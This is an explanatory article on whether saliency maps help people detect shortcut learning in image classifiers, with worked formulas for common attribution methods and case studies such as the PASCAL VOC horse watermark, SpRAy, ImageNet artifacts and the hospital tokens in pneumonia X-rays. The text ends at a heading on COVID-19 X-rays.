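# Do saliency maps help people detect shortcut learning in image classifiers?

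## What are shortcut learning and saliency maps?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most are neural networks. Engineers train such a network on many labeled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which features of a picture the network should use, so the network sometimes learns to rely on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as a watermark on photographs of horses or a hospital's metal token on an X-ray. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and learning to rely on it shortcut learning.

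A saliency map is an image that colors each pixel or region by its importance for one prediction. An attribution method calculates that importance. The map is a post-hoc explanation because the method runs on a finished model without changing it. In several controlled experiments, people who saw saliency maps did not reliably notice a cue that nobody had told them about. The maps still have a reputation for exposing shortcuts because they can show, for example, color on a watermark instead of on the horse in a photo.

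### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails when conditions change. It gives the example of a network trained on images in which cows appear only on grass. The network can do well by detecting the grass, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach.

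The standard way to test a classifier is to split the collected pictures at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the held-out part. This can expose a network that has merely memorized its training pictures, but it cannot expose one that recognizes cows by the grass under them, because the held-out pictures come from the same source and also show cows on grass.

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures correctly by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. Held-out pictures made the same way keep all three patterns, so accuracy on them can't show which rule the network learned. The researchers found that it had learned location only when they broke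 the link between shape and location, and accuracy fell to chance.

A network that relies on a shortcut can be much less accurate on images without it. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes with working code that an AI model largely wrote, compares two small networks that tell cats from automobiles. The first was trained on clean photographs, and the second on photographs in which every automobile had a white square, five pixels wide, in the top left corner. On test pictures with the square, the second network was right 98.0% of the time and the first 83.5%. On clean test pictures, the second was right only 63.0% of the time and the first 86.5%. Someone who tested the networks only on pictures with the square would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on clean pictures.

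Text classifiers also learn shortcuts. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes one that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. It relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class.

Images from a different source can expose a shortcut if the feature the classifier relies on no longer goes with the label. This can happen by luck, as when a model trained at one hospital is tested at another. To do it deliberately, someone has to suspect the shortcut first, for example by guessing that a classifier uses grass to recognize cows and then testing it on photos of cows on beaches. Saliency maps are appealing because they might give people a reason to suspect a particular shortcut.

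### How each method computes a map

Attribution methods start from the score $S_c(x)$ that the network outputs for class $c$ given image $x$. Each method uses this score differently, so the meaning of a bright pixel depends on the method. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them make assumptions, for instance about how to represent a missing feature or how to distribute credit backward through the network.

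The input gradient is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The map's value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

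$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

where $k$ runs over the three color channels. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole map. Each number is a rate: how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The absolute value throws away the direction of the change.

Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative fluctuates at scales too small to matter, and found a pixel whose derivative swung sharply between two images that no human could tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this $n$ times and average:

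$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each number in this map is the average rate of change over many noisy copies of the image. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

Both methods fail where the score has leveled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient gives the input no importance, although the input alone lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for "no information" and is often plain black. It adds up the gradients along the straight line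 from the baseline to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the entire rise. In general, the numbers in the map sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, so each number is one pixel's share of that difference. The method's weakness is that a pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets exactly zero. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that, with a black baseline, the black pixels of a black camera can never receive credit.

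Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record where some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer. They average these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get one weight per map, then add up the maps using those weights and set negative totals to zero:

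$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Each number in this map is the positive evidence for the class that the method attributes to one cell of a grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid had only 14 × 14 cells. Software stretches it to the size of the photograph, which produces the soft blobs typical of Grad-CAM.

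Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to hand back. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the full score at the output and distribute it backward, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ that feeds it the share

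$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs sent it 3 and 1, they get back 4.5 and 1.5. At the end every pixel holds a part of the score, positive if it counts as evidence for the class and negative if it counts against. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, red marks evidence for the class and blue evidence against it. LRP is really a family. Bach and colleagues define it by constraints that many formulas can satisfy, and practitioners combine several, including a version with a small constant in the denominator to keep it away from zero.

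Occlusion produces a saliency map without using gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether a network locates the object in a picture or just uses the surroundings, which is close to asking whether it relies on a shortcut. They slid a gray square across the picture and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position, so low values mark the important places. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian pictured with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell steeply and "tennis ball" became the network's top label.

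LIME hides patches too, but many at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues divide the photograph into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and make many copies $z$ in which a random selection of patches is gray. They run each copy through the classifier and note the probability $f(z)$ of the class. Then they fit a simple linear model that predicts this probability from the list $z'$ of visible patches (1 for visible, 0 for gray), choosing weights $w$ to minimize

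$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies close to the original, and a cap on the number of nonzero weights keeps the result readable. A patch's weight estimates how much the probability rises when the patch is visible rather than gray. The method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, but it has to run the classifier many times. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

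### A two-feature example

Consider a made-up classifier with two inputs. One, $a$, is the amount of animal evidence in the picture. The other, $t$, is 1 if the picture carries a text tag and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$S = 0.4a + 2.0t$$

The tag has five times the weight of the animal, so this classifier relies on a shortcut. Its gradient is the pair of weights, 0.4 for the animal and 2.0 for the tag. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the input's value. For a linear model, this product equals what the input adds to the score, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as a way to divide up the score similarly in deep networks. The results below assume one unit of animal evidence in each picture.

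| Picture | Score | Gradient: animal | Gradient: tag | Gradient times input: animal | Gradient times input: tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tag ($a=1$, $t=1$) | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Without the tag ($a=1$, $t=0$) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

On the tagged picture, both methods give the tag much more importance than the animal. On the untagged picture, the gradient stays the same because a linear score has the same slope everywhere, while gradient times input gives the tag 2.0 × 0 = 0. The classifier has the same defect in both rows, but someone who had only untagged pictures and gradient-times-input maps would find all the importance on the animal.

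Both figures are correct. The gradient measures how the score would respond if a faint tag appeared. The product measures what the tag contributed to this score, which is nothing when the tag is missing. SmoothGrad would give the same value as the gradient, because the gradient is constant here and averaging doesn't change it. LRP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline would give the missing tag zero. With a tagged picture as the baseline, Integrated Gradients would register the tag's absence as (0 − 1) × 2.0 = −2.0, but hardly anyone would choose that baseline without already suspecting the tag.

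In a real network, the tag has no input or weight of its own. The network has to detect it from pixels, and a detector that is switched off can pass back a gradient of zero. For the network trained on the white squares, Birchfield measured how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the five-pixel corner. On marked pictures, it did so 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean pictures, without the square, the figures were 56% and 92%. So the gradient still flagged the absent cue, but only about half the time. The 92% for Grad-CAM is surprising because Grad-CAM also multiplies by activations, so it might be expected to lose the cue when the square is absent. Birchfield takes this as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more, but one small network trained on 600 pictures is weak evidence for that.

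### Three questions that are easy to run together

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. For a saliency map to help her, the map has to reflect the model, she has to see the tag in the map, and she has to conclude that the model is defective. People often treat evidence for one of these steps as evidence for all three.

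Whether a saliency map reflects the model depends only on the algorithm and the network, not on the person reading the map. A map can give a false alarm by highlighting a spurious cue (a feature that correlates with the label but is irrelevant to the task) that the model does not rely on. It can also miss a shortcut that the model does rely on. To check for either error, researchers need to know what the model uses. They can plant a cue during training, as Birchfield did, and confirm the model's reliance with an intervention test, in which they add, remove or alter the cue and measure how the prediction changes. A saliency map cannot replace that test. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions that researchers seldom state.

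The papers that introduced these methods judged many maps by eye, which can bias the evaluation. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they rated a map more favorably when it highlighted the object and not the background. By that standard, a map that correctly showed a model relying on grass in the background would be rated poorly. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that when a map highlights something strange, the usual tests cannot distinguish whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

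Birchfield's hit rates don't measure whether a person sees the cue in the map, because a program that had the corner's coordinates counted the hits. The engineer has to find the cue without coordinates, from patches of color on an X-ray. There may be several patches, and in a coarse Grad-CAM map the patch over the tag also covers whatever is next to it.

A person may notice the color on the tag without concluding that the model is defective. Adebayo and colleagues hold that deciding whether a cue is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject, and Geirhos and colleagues hold that the intended rule depends on the observer. Grass is a reasonable clue that an animal is a cow in everyday life, and people also recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings. Experiments on this step need to ask participants to judge the model. Adebayo and colleagues asked people how likely they were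 to recommend a model for deployment, and why. Other experiments use forward prediction, in which people guess what the model will output for a new image. This is a different skill, and people can do it well without judging the model defective.

### Known and unknown cues, visible and non-visible cues

A cue is known if the person examining the model already suspects it or has heard about it, and unknown otherwise, so the same hospital tag can be known to one engineer and unknown to her colleague.

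Someone who already suspects a particular cue can use a saliency map to confirm the suspicion. In the method Adebayo and colleagues describe, the person takes images that contain the suspected cue, computes the map for the class that the cue goes with, and checks whether the map highlights the cue. In the two-feature example, this means choosing the tagged picture. Every step requires a suspicion, and a person who has one can run an intervention test instead of using the map. An engineer who doesn't know the cue has to choose the images and the class without that guidance, and may never open a picture with a tag in it.

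The other distinction is between visible and non-visible cues. A visible cue is a distinct mark, such as the text tag and the striped pattern that Adebayo and colleagues used. A non-visible cue does not stand out, such as the blur they applied to the background. Maps are at a disadvantage with non-visible cues because they show where something is but not what it is. If a map highlights the background of a dog photograph, a viewer may think of the lawn, the lighting or the sofa long before thinking of blur.

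Some cues have no particular location in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", since graying out a few patches leaves the tone of the rest intact. Geirhos and colleagues describe other shortcuts that consist of fine, high-frequency patterns almost invisible to humans. Even a perfectly faithful map of such a shortcut would highlight pixels that look normal to the viewer.

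## How did saliency maps expose watermarks in photographs?

The best-known shortcut that a saliency map has exposed is a copyright tag on photographs of horses. The tag was easy to reveal with a map because it is visible and sits near the edge of the picture, apart from the animal. Researchers call a model that gets the right answer from such a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

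### The horse photographs in PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers on 20 classes, such as "horse", "boat" and "sheep". Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (*Analyzing Classifiers*, 2016) used it to compare two designs. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It measures local patterns across the picture, summarizes them statistically for the whole picture and for seven sections of it, and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

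The team belonged to the group that had developed LRP. They wanted to know how much each classifier relies on context, meaning everything around the object, so they extended LRP to Fisher vectors. They were not looking for watermarks. To check the new maps, they disturbed patches of a picture with random noise, starting with the patches with the highest relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than when they disturbed patches in random order.

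The two classifiers were almost equally good at ranking horse pictures above others, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. (Over all 20 classes, the network was well ahead, with 72% against 60%.) But their maps looked very different. On one horse photograph, LRP put the network's relevance on the horse and nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance in the bottom left corner, where the researchers then found a copyright tag. They averaged the maps for a random sample of 47 to 177 pictures from each class, and the same corner stood out in the average for horses. They do not report how many individual maps they looked at before noticing it.

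Their measure of context would probably not have led them to the tag. It divides the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box around the object by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, boats scored 1.08 because the classifier relied on the water. Horses scored only 0.40, and seven other classes scored higher. A small tag on some of the pictures adds little to such an average, so somebody had to look at where the relevance was to find it.

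Editing photographs confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the team erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier's map changed completely, while the network's hardly changed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse once the tag was edited out, and that it classified a sports car in a meadow as a horse once the tag was pasted in. These edits are better evidence than the map, particularly since a 2026 experiment has raised questions about what a highlighted watermark proves. They cover only a few pictures, but results on the test set support them. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the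 network.

About 20% of the horse pictures carried the watermark, all of them from one horse-themed website. Retellings tend to omit this figure. Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute where some of the team worked, writes on its website that the model relied on the watermark rather than on the horse. That claim is too strong, because the classifier scored 80% on the horse class even though four out of five horse pictures had no watermark. Many of the other pictures came from riding tournaments, and there the classifier relied on the hurdles, which is also a shortcut.

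### How SpRAy sorts the maps

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, and sensible maps for individual pictures do not show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a large set of maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every map.

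The program first computes an LRP map for every picture of one class. It then shrinks each map to the same small grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. The PASCAL VOC analysis used a 20 × 20 grid, but grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.

Next it links each map to the $k$ maps that resemble it most, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't. The program puts these values in a matrix $W$, puts the number of links of each map on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and computes the eigenvalues of

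$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real saliency maps rarely form completely unlinked groups, so in practice separate groups show up as a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap.

A made-up case with four maps shows why this works. Maps 1 and 2 both highlight a tag, and maps 3 and 4 both highlight a horse. With a link of strength 1 inside each pair and nothing between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. A faint link of strength 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. The jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, so the two groups are still easy to find. (For PASCAL VOC the researchers used a normalized version of $L$, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

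Finally, the program assigns every map to a group based only on how similar the maps are as grids of numbers. It does not identify tags. In the 2019 version, a person reads the eigenvalues and picks the classes that look odd. The person then compares a group's maps with the photographs, works out what the highlighted regions have in common, and decides whether a classifier should use that feature.

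For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" ranked first of the 20 classes by eigenvalues. Its maps fell into four groups, which the researchers identified as horse with rider, hurdles, tag in portrait pictures and tag in landscape pictures. The tag formed two groups because it falls in different grid cells in portrait and landscape pictures. This version of SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, so a cue that appeared in a different place in every picture might not form a group. The researchers found no such groups when they clustered the photographs instead of the maps.

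By then, though, they had known about the tag for three years, so the horse analysis shows only that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The airplane analysis is better evidence that it can find an unknown one. It examined the neural network that had looked sensible on horses.

The researchers had already inspected this network's maps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong. SpRAy showed unusually large eigengaps for "aeroplane", and in one small group of maps the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded oblong photographs by repeating their border pixels. In photographs of airplanes in flight, this padding produced smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane".

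To confirm this, they instead made the pictures square by mirroring the edge, by cropping, or by filling the bands with sky blue, a random color or random noise. Each alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score for airplane pictures. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least, as one would expect if the network was responding to smooth, sky-like borders. They also added sky-blue bands to about 4,700 pictures without an airplane, which raised the "aeroplane" score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides. However, the researchers say the network did not depend mainly on the border to recognize airplanes.

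A person could easily miss this because a highlighted strip of blue sky at the edge of one airplane photograph looks like ordinary use of context. It becomes suspicious only when several maps highlight the same strip in the same place.

### The search through ImageNet

The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,000 classes and over a million pictures, too many for anyone to read the eigenvalues class by class. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated that step for VGG-16, a widely used neural network. For each class they sorted the maps into groups in several different ways. For each sorting $C$ they computed a separability score $R(C)$, which is high when the groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside them. The average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of sortings,

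$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

ranks the classes by how likely they are to contain something odd.

This team shared members with the earlier one. They expected ImageNet to contain artifacts but did not know which ones. To check the ranking, they judged 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score separated classes with a suspicious feature from those without one quite well. In the other two sets it did no better than chance, and even the bottom 20 included a few classes with suspicious features. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments of the pictures were subjective.

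A test with planted cues shows similar limits. Ten networks were trained on handwritten digits, each with 20% of the examples of one digit colored. For six of the ten digits, the maps split clearly into colored and plain examples. For the digit 8, $\tau$ stayed near zero even though the network was quite inclined to label any digit in that color an 8, so a low score does not show that a class is free of shortcuts.

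A high separability score also doesn't prove that a group of images reflects a shortcut, so a person had to tell the suspicious group from the harmless one. For "swimming trunks", the most separable group consisted of good pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious group, in which the relevance lay on bare male torsos, ranked third out of 32, and it emerged only when the researchers clustered relevance inside the network instead of on the pixels.

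Three other classes had watermarks, similar to the horse tag. "Carton" had one in Chinese characters across the middle of many pictures and another, from the trading site Alibaba, at the bottom right. "Garbage truck" had a watermark at the bottom left, and "mountain bike" had a gray border with a watermark. In "stole", the maps highlighted the heads of the mannequins that wore the garment. "Laptop", which was near the top of the ranking, contained a large batch of almost identical computer-drawn laptops seen from behind.

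Then the team measured how much six of these features affected the network's predictions. They pasted each feature onto every picture in a test set of 100 classes and compared two versions of the network. One had received ordinary extra training, and the other had received the same amount with the feature pasted onto pictures of all classes, so that the feature no longer predicted any particular class.

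| Pasted feature | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| Cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles | Accuracy of the ordinary network collapsed; the retrained one recovered to about 50% |
| Chinese characters ("carton") | The retrained network did clearly better |
| Mannequin head ("stole") | The retrained network did slightly better |
| Watermark ("garbage truck") | Both networks lost only a little accuracy |
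| Alibaba watermark ("carton") | Both networks lost only a little accuracy |
| Rounded picture corners ("stole") | Neither network lost much accuracy |

So three of the six features hardly mattered, although the maps and the clustering had picked them out. Anders and colleagues call the garbage truck result somewhat surprising. They suggest that the Alibaba mark hardly mattered because the usual cropping removes it before the network receives the picture. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) gives the same reason for doubting that VGG-16 learned from the web addresses and timestamps in that corner.

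The large effects also need careful interpretation. A jigsaw pattern over a whole photograph hides part of the picture, and a network trained on such pictures will classify them better whether or not it ever used a shortcut. The pattern is also what makes a picture a picture of a jigsaw puzzle, so it is odd to count it as an irrelevant cue.

The mannequin heads were harder to test by pasting because they vary from picture to picture. The team instead found a direction in the network's internal activations that separates pictures with a mannequin head from pictures without one, and shifted the activations for every test picture along it. At one layer, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the largest score for a picture, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. This confirms that the direction affects the network's scores, but it doesn't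 show that the direction represents only mannequin heads, which the researchers judged from further LRP maps.

The Chinese watermark is the best-supported example, and it affects classes other than "carton". *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a map for the class "safe" that highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where a watermark lay. The researchers identified the network's filters that responded to the mark, switched off the 20 most relevant ones step by step, and concluded that several classes shared the shortcut. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) add "monitor", "broom" and "apron" to the affected classes.

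### Models that learn without labels

All of these classifiers learned from labeled pictures. Many newer systems start with an unsupervised model, which learns from pictures without task-specific labels and turns each picture into a list of numbers called a representation. Engineers then train small classifiers on these representations. If the representations depend on a watermark, every classifier trained on them may depend on it too.

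Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for this at TU Berlin, in a study that later appeared in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence, as heise's *Smart Hans effect* reports. An unsupervised model has no class score to explain, so they explained similarity instead. Their method, BiLRP, takes two pictures $x$ and $x'$ and computes

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

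where $\Phi_k$ is the $k$-th number in the representation and $\otimes$ multiplies the relevance of every pixel in one picture by the relevance of every pixel in the other. The result scores pairs of places. A high score for the pair "lower left corner, lower left corner" means that these two corners make the pictures similar in the model's representation.

The researchers first tried BiLRP on PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, using chest X-rays from two sources. A COVID-19 classifier built on this model had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes, but in the more varied source it wrongly reported COVID-19 for 40% of the scans labeled negative. The researchers therefore knew something was wrong before they computed a map. BiLRP showed that the model treated two COVID-19 scans as similar because both had writing on them. The researchers illustrated this with two pairs of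 scans and supported it with the difference in accuracy between the sources, which is weaker evidence than a test with the writing erased would have been.

For ordinary photographs, the researchers used three general models. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins had learned to give similar representations to different crops of the same picture. BiLRP attributed the similarity CLIP found between pictures of garbage trucks to a logo in the lower left corner, a cue the ImageNet search had already flagged in this class. For pictures of fish, the maps for all three models highlighted people instead of the fish. To measure the effect, the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, and for fish they kept only the pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracy in percent of classifiers built on each model, with an ordinary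 supervised network for comparison.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and barely affected the other models. This matches the maps, since BiLRP had highlighted the truck itself for SimCLR and BarlowTwins. It also makes the earlier garbage truck result less puzzling, because a supervised network barely reacted to the logo here too. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. This is one of the better-confirmed cases because adding the logo reduced accuracy and disabling CLIP's response to it reversed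 the loss. The fish result is less certain because the test used different pictures instead of editing the person out of the same picture, and the supervised network also lost two points.

Their last case involved a cue that was not visible. D2Neighbors is a simple program that spots faulty products by comparing a photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of good products and treating a large difference as a sign of a defect. In the LRP maps, most of the relevance lay on the actual defects, with some scattered over the background. Someone who saw only these maps might well have approved the program. The researchers then split the relevance by spatial frequency, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and averaged it over all the defective test pictures. Much of the background relevance came from very fine detail unrelated to defects.

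They tested this by shrinking the photographs with a better method, which smooths away the finest detail. The program then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. With a blur step added before the program, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one.

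## How were hospital tokens and other medical shortcuts found?

Saliency maps gave researchers their first sign of the horse tag and the airplane border. But in the best-known medical cases, researchers first saw a model do worse on X-rays from another hospital, then computed maps to learn why. They already knew something was wrong, a warning that an engineer doesn't have when a model seems good.

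### The metal token in pneumonia X-rays

When technicians take a chest X-ray, they often place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right. It shows up in a corner of the image, and its style varies between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) set out to learn whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital also works at others, not to study the token.

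They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A network trained on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 on X-rays from Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana than on new ones from its own hospital. A third network, trained on X-rays from both hospitals, had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals but only 0.815 in Indiana.

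The AUC of 0.931 looks odd even without the Indiana result, because the same network's AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In the mixed set, most X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and most without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images at all, gives an AUC of 0.861.

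Only after these tests did the researchers plan the analysis that produced the maps. They trained a separate network to name the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. To see what gave the hospital away, they used a forerunner of Grad-CAM that applies the network's final weights to each cell of a 7 × 7 grid. This gives every cell $(i,j)$ its own score $Y_{ij}$ for each hospital, and so its own probability that the X-ray came from NIH:

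$$P_{ij}(\text{NIH}) = \frac{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}}}{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}} + e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{Mount Sinai}}} + e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{Indiana}}}}$$

In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A cell in a late layer also takes in information from outside its own square, so this doesn't mean that every patch of the X-ray would be enough alone. A map of these probabilities would be bright nearly everywhere, so for the individual pictures the researchers subtracted the other hospitals' scores from the NIH score, then subtracted the average over the image. This left only the most influential places. The metal token stands out in these pictures.

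The well-known image of the highlighted token comes from a network that identifies hospitals, not from one that detects pneumonia. The image also leaves out most of the evidence the network had. Zech and colleagues say the network did not need the token. They did not erase or swap tokens to see whether a pneumonia prediction changed.

Their evidence that pneumonia networks use the hospital as a shortcut comes from a different experiment. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

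| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the same two hospitals, but they did not improve on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a cue. The experiment doesn't show which features of the X-rays they used to identify the hospital.

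In the same study, a network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colors and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, without a saliency map.

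### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

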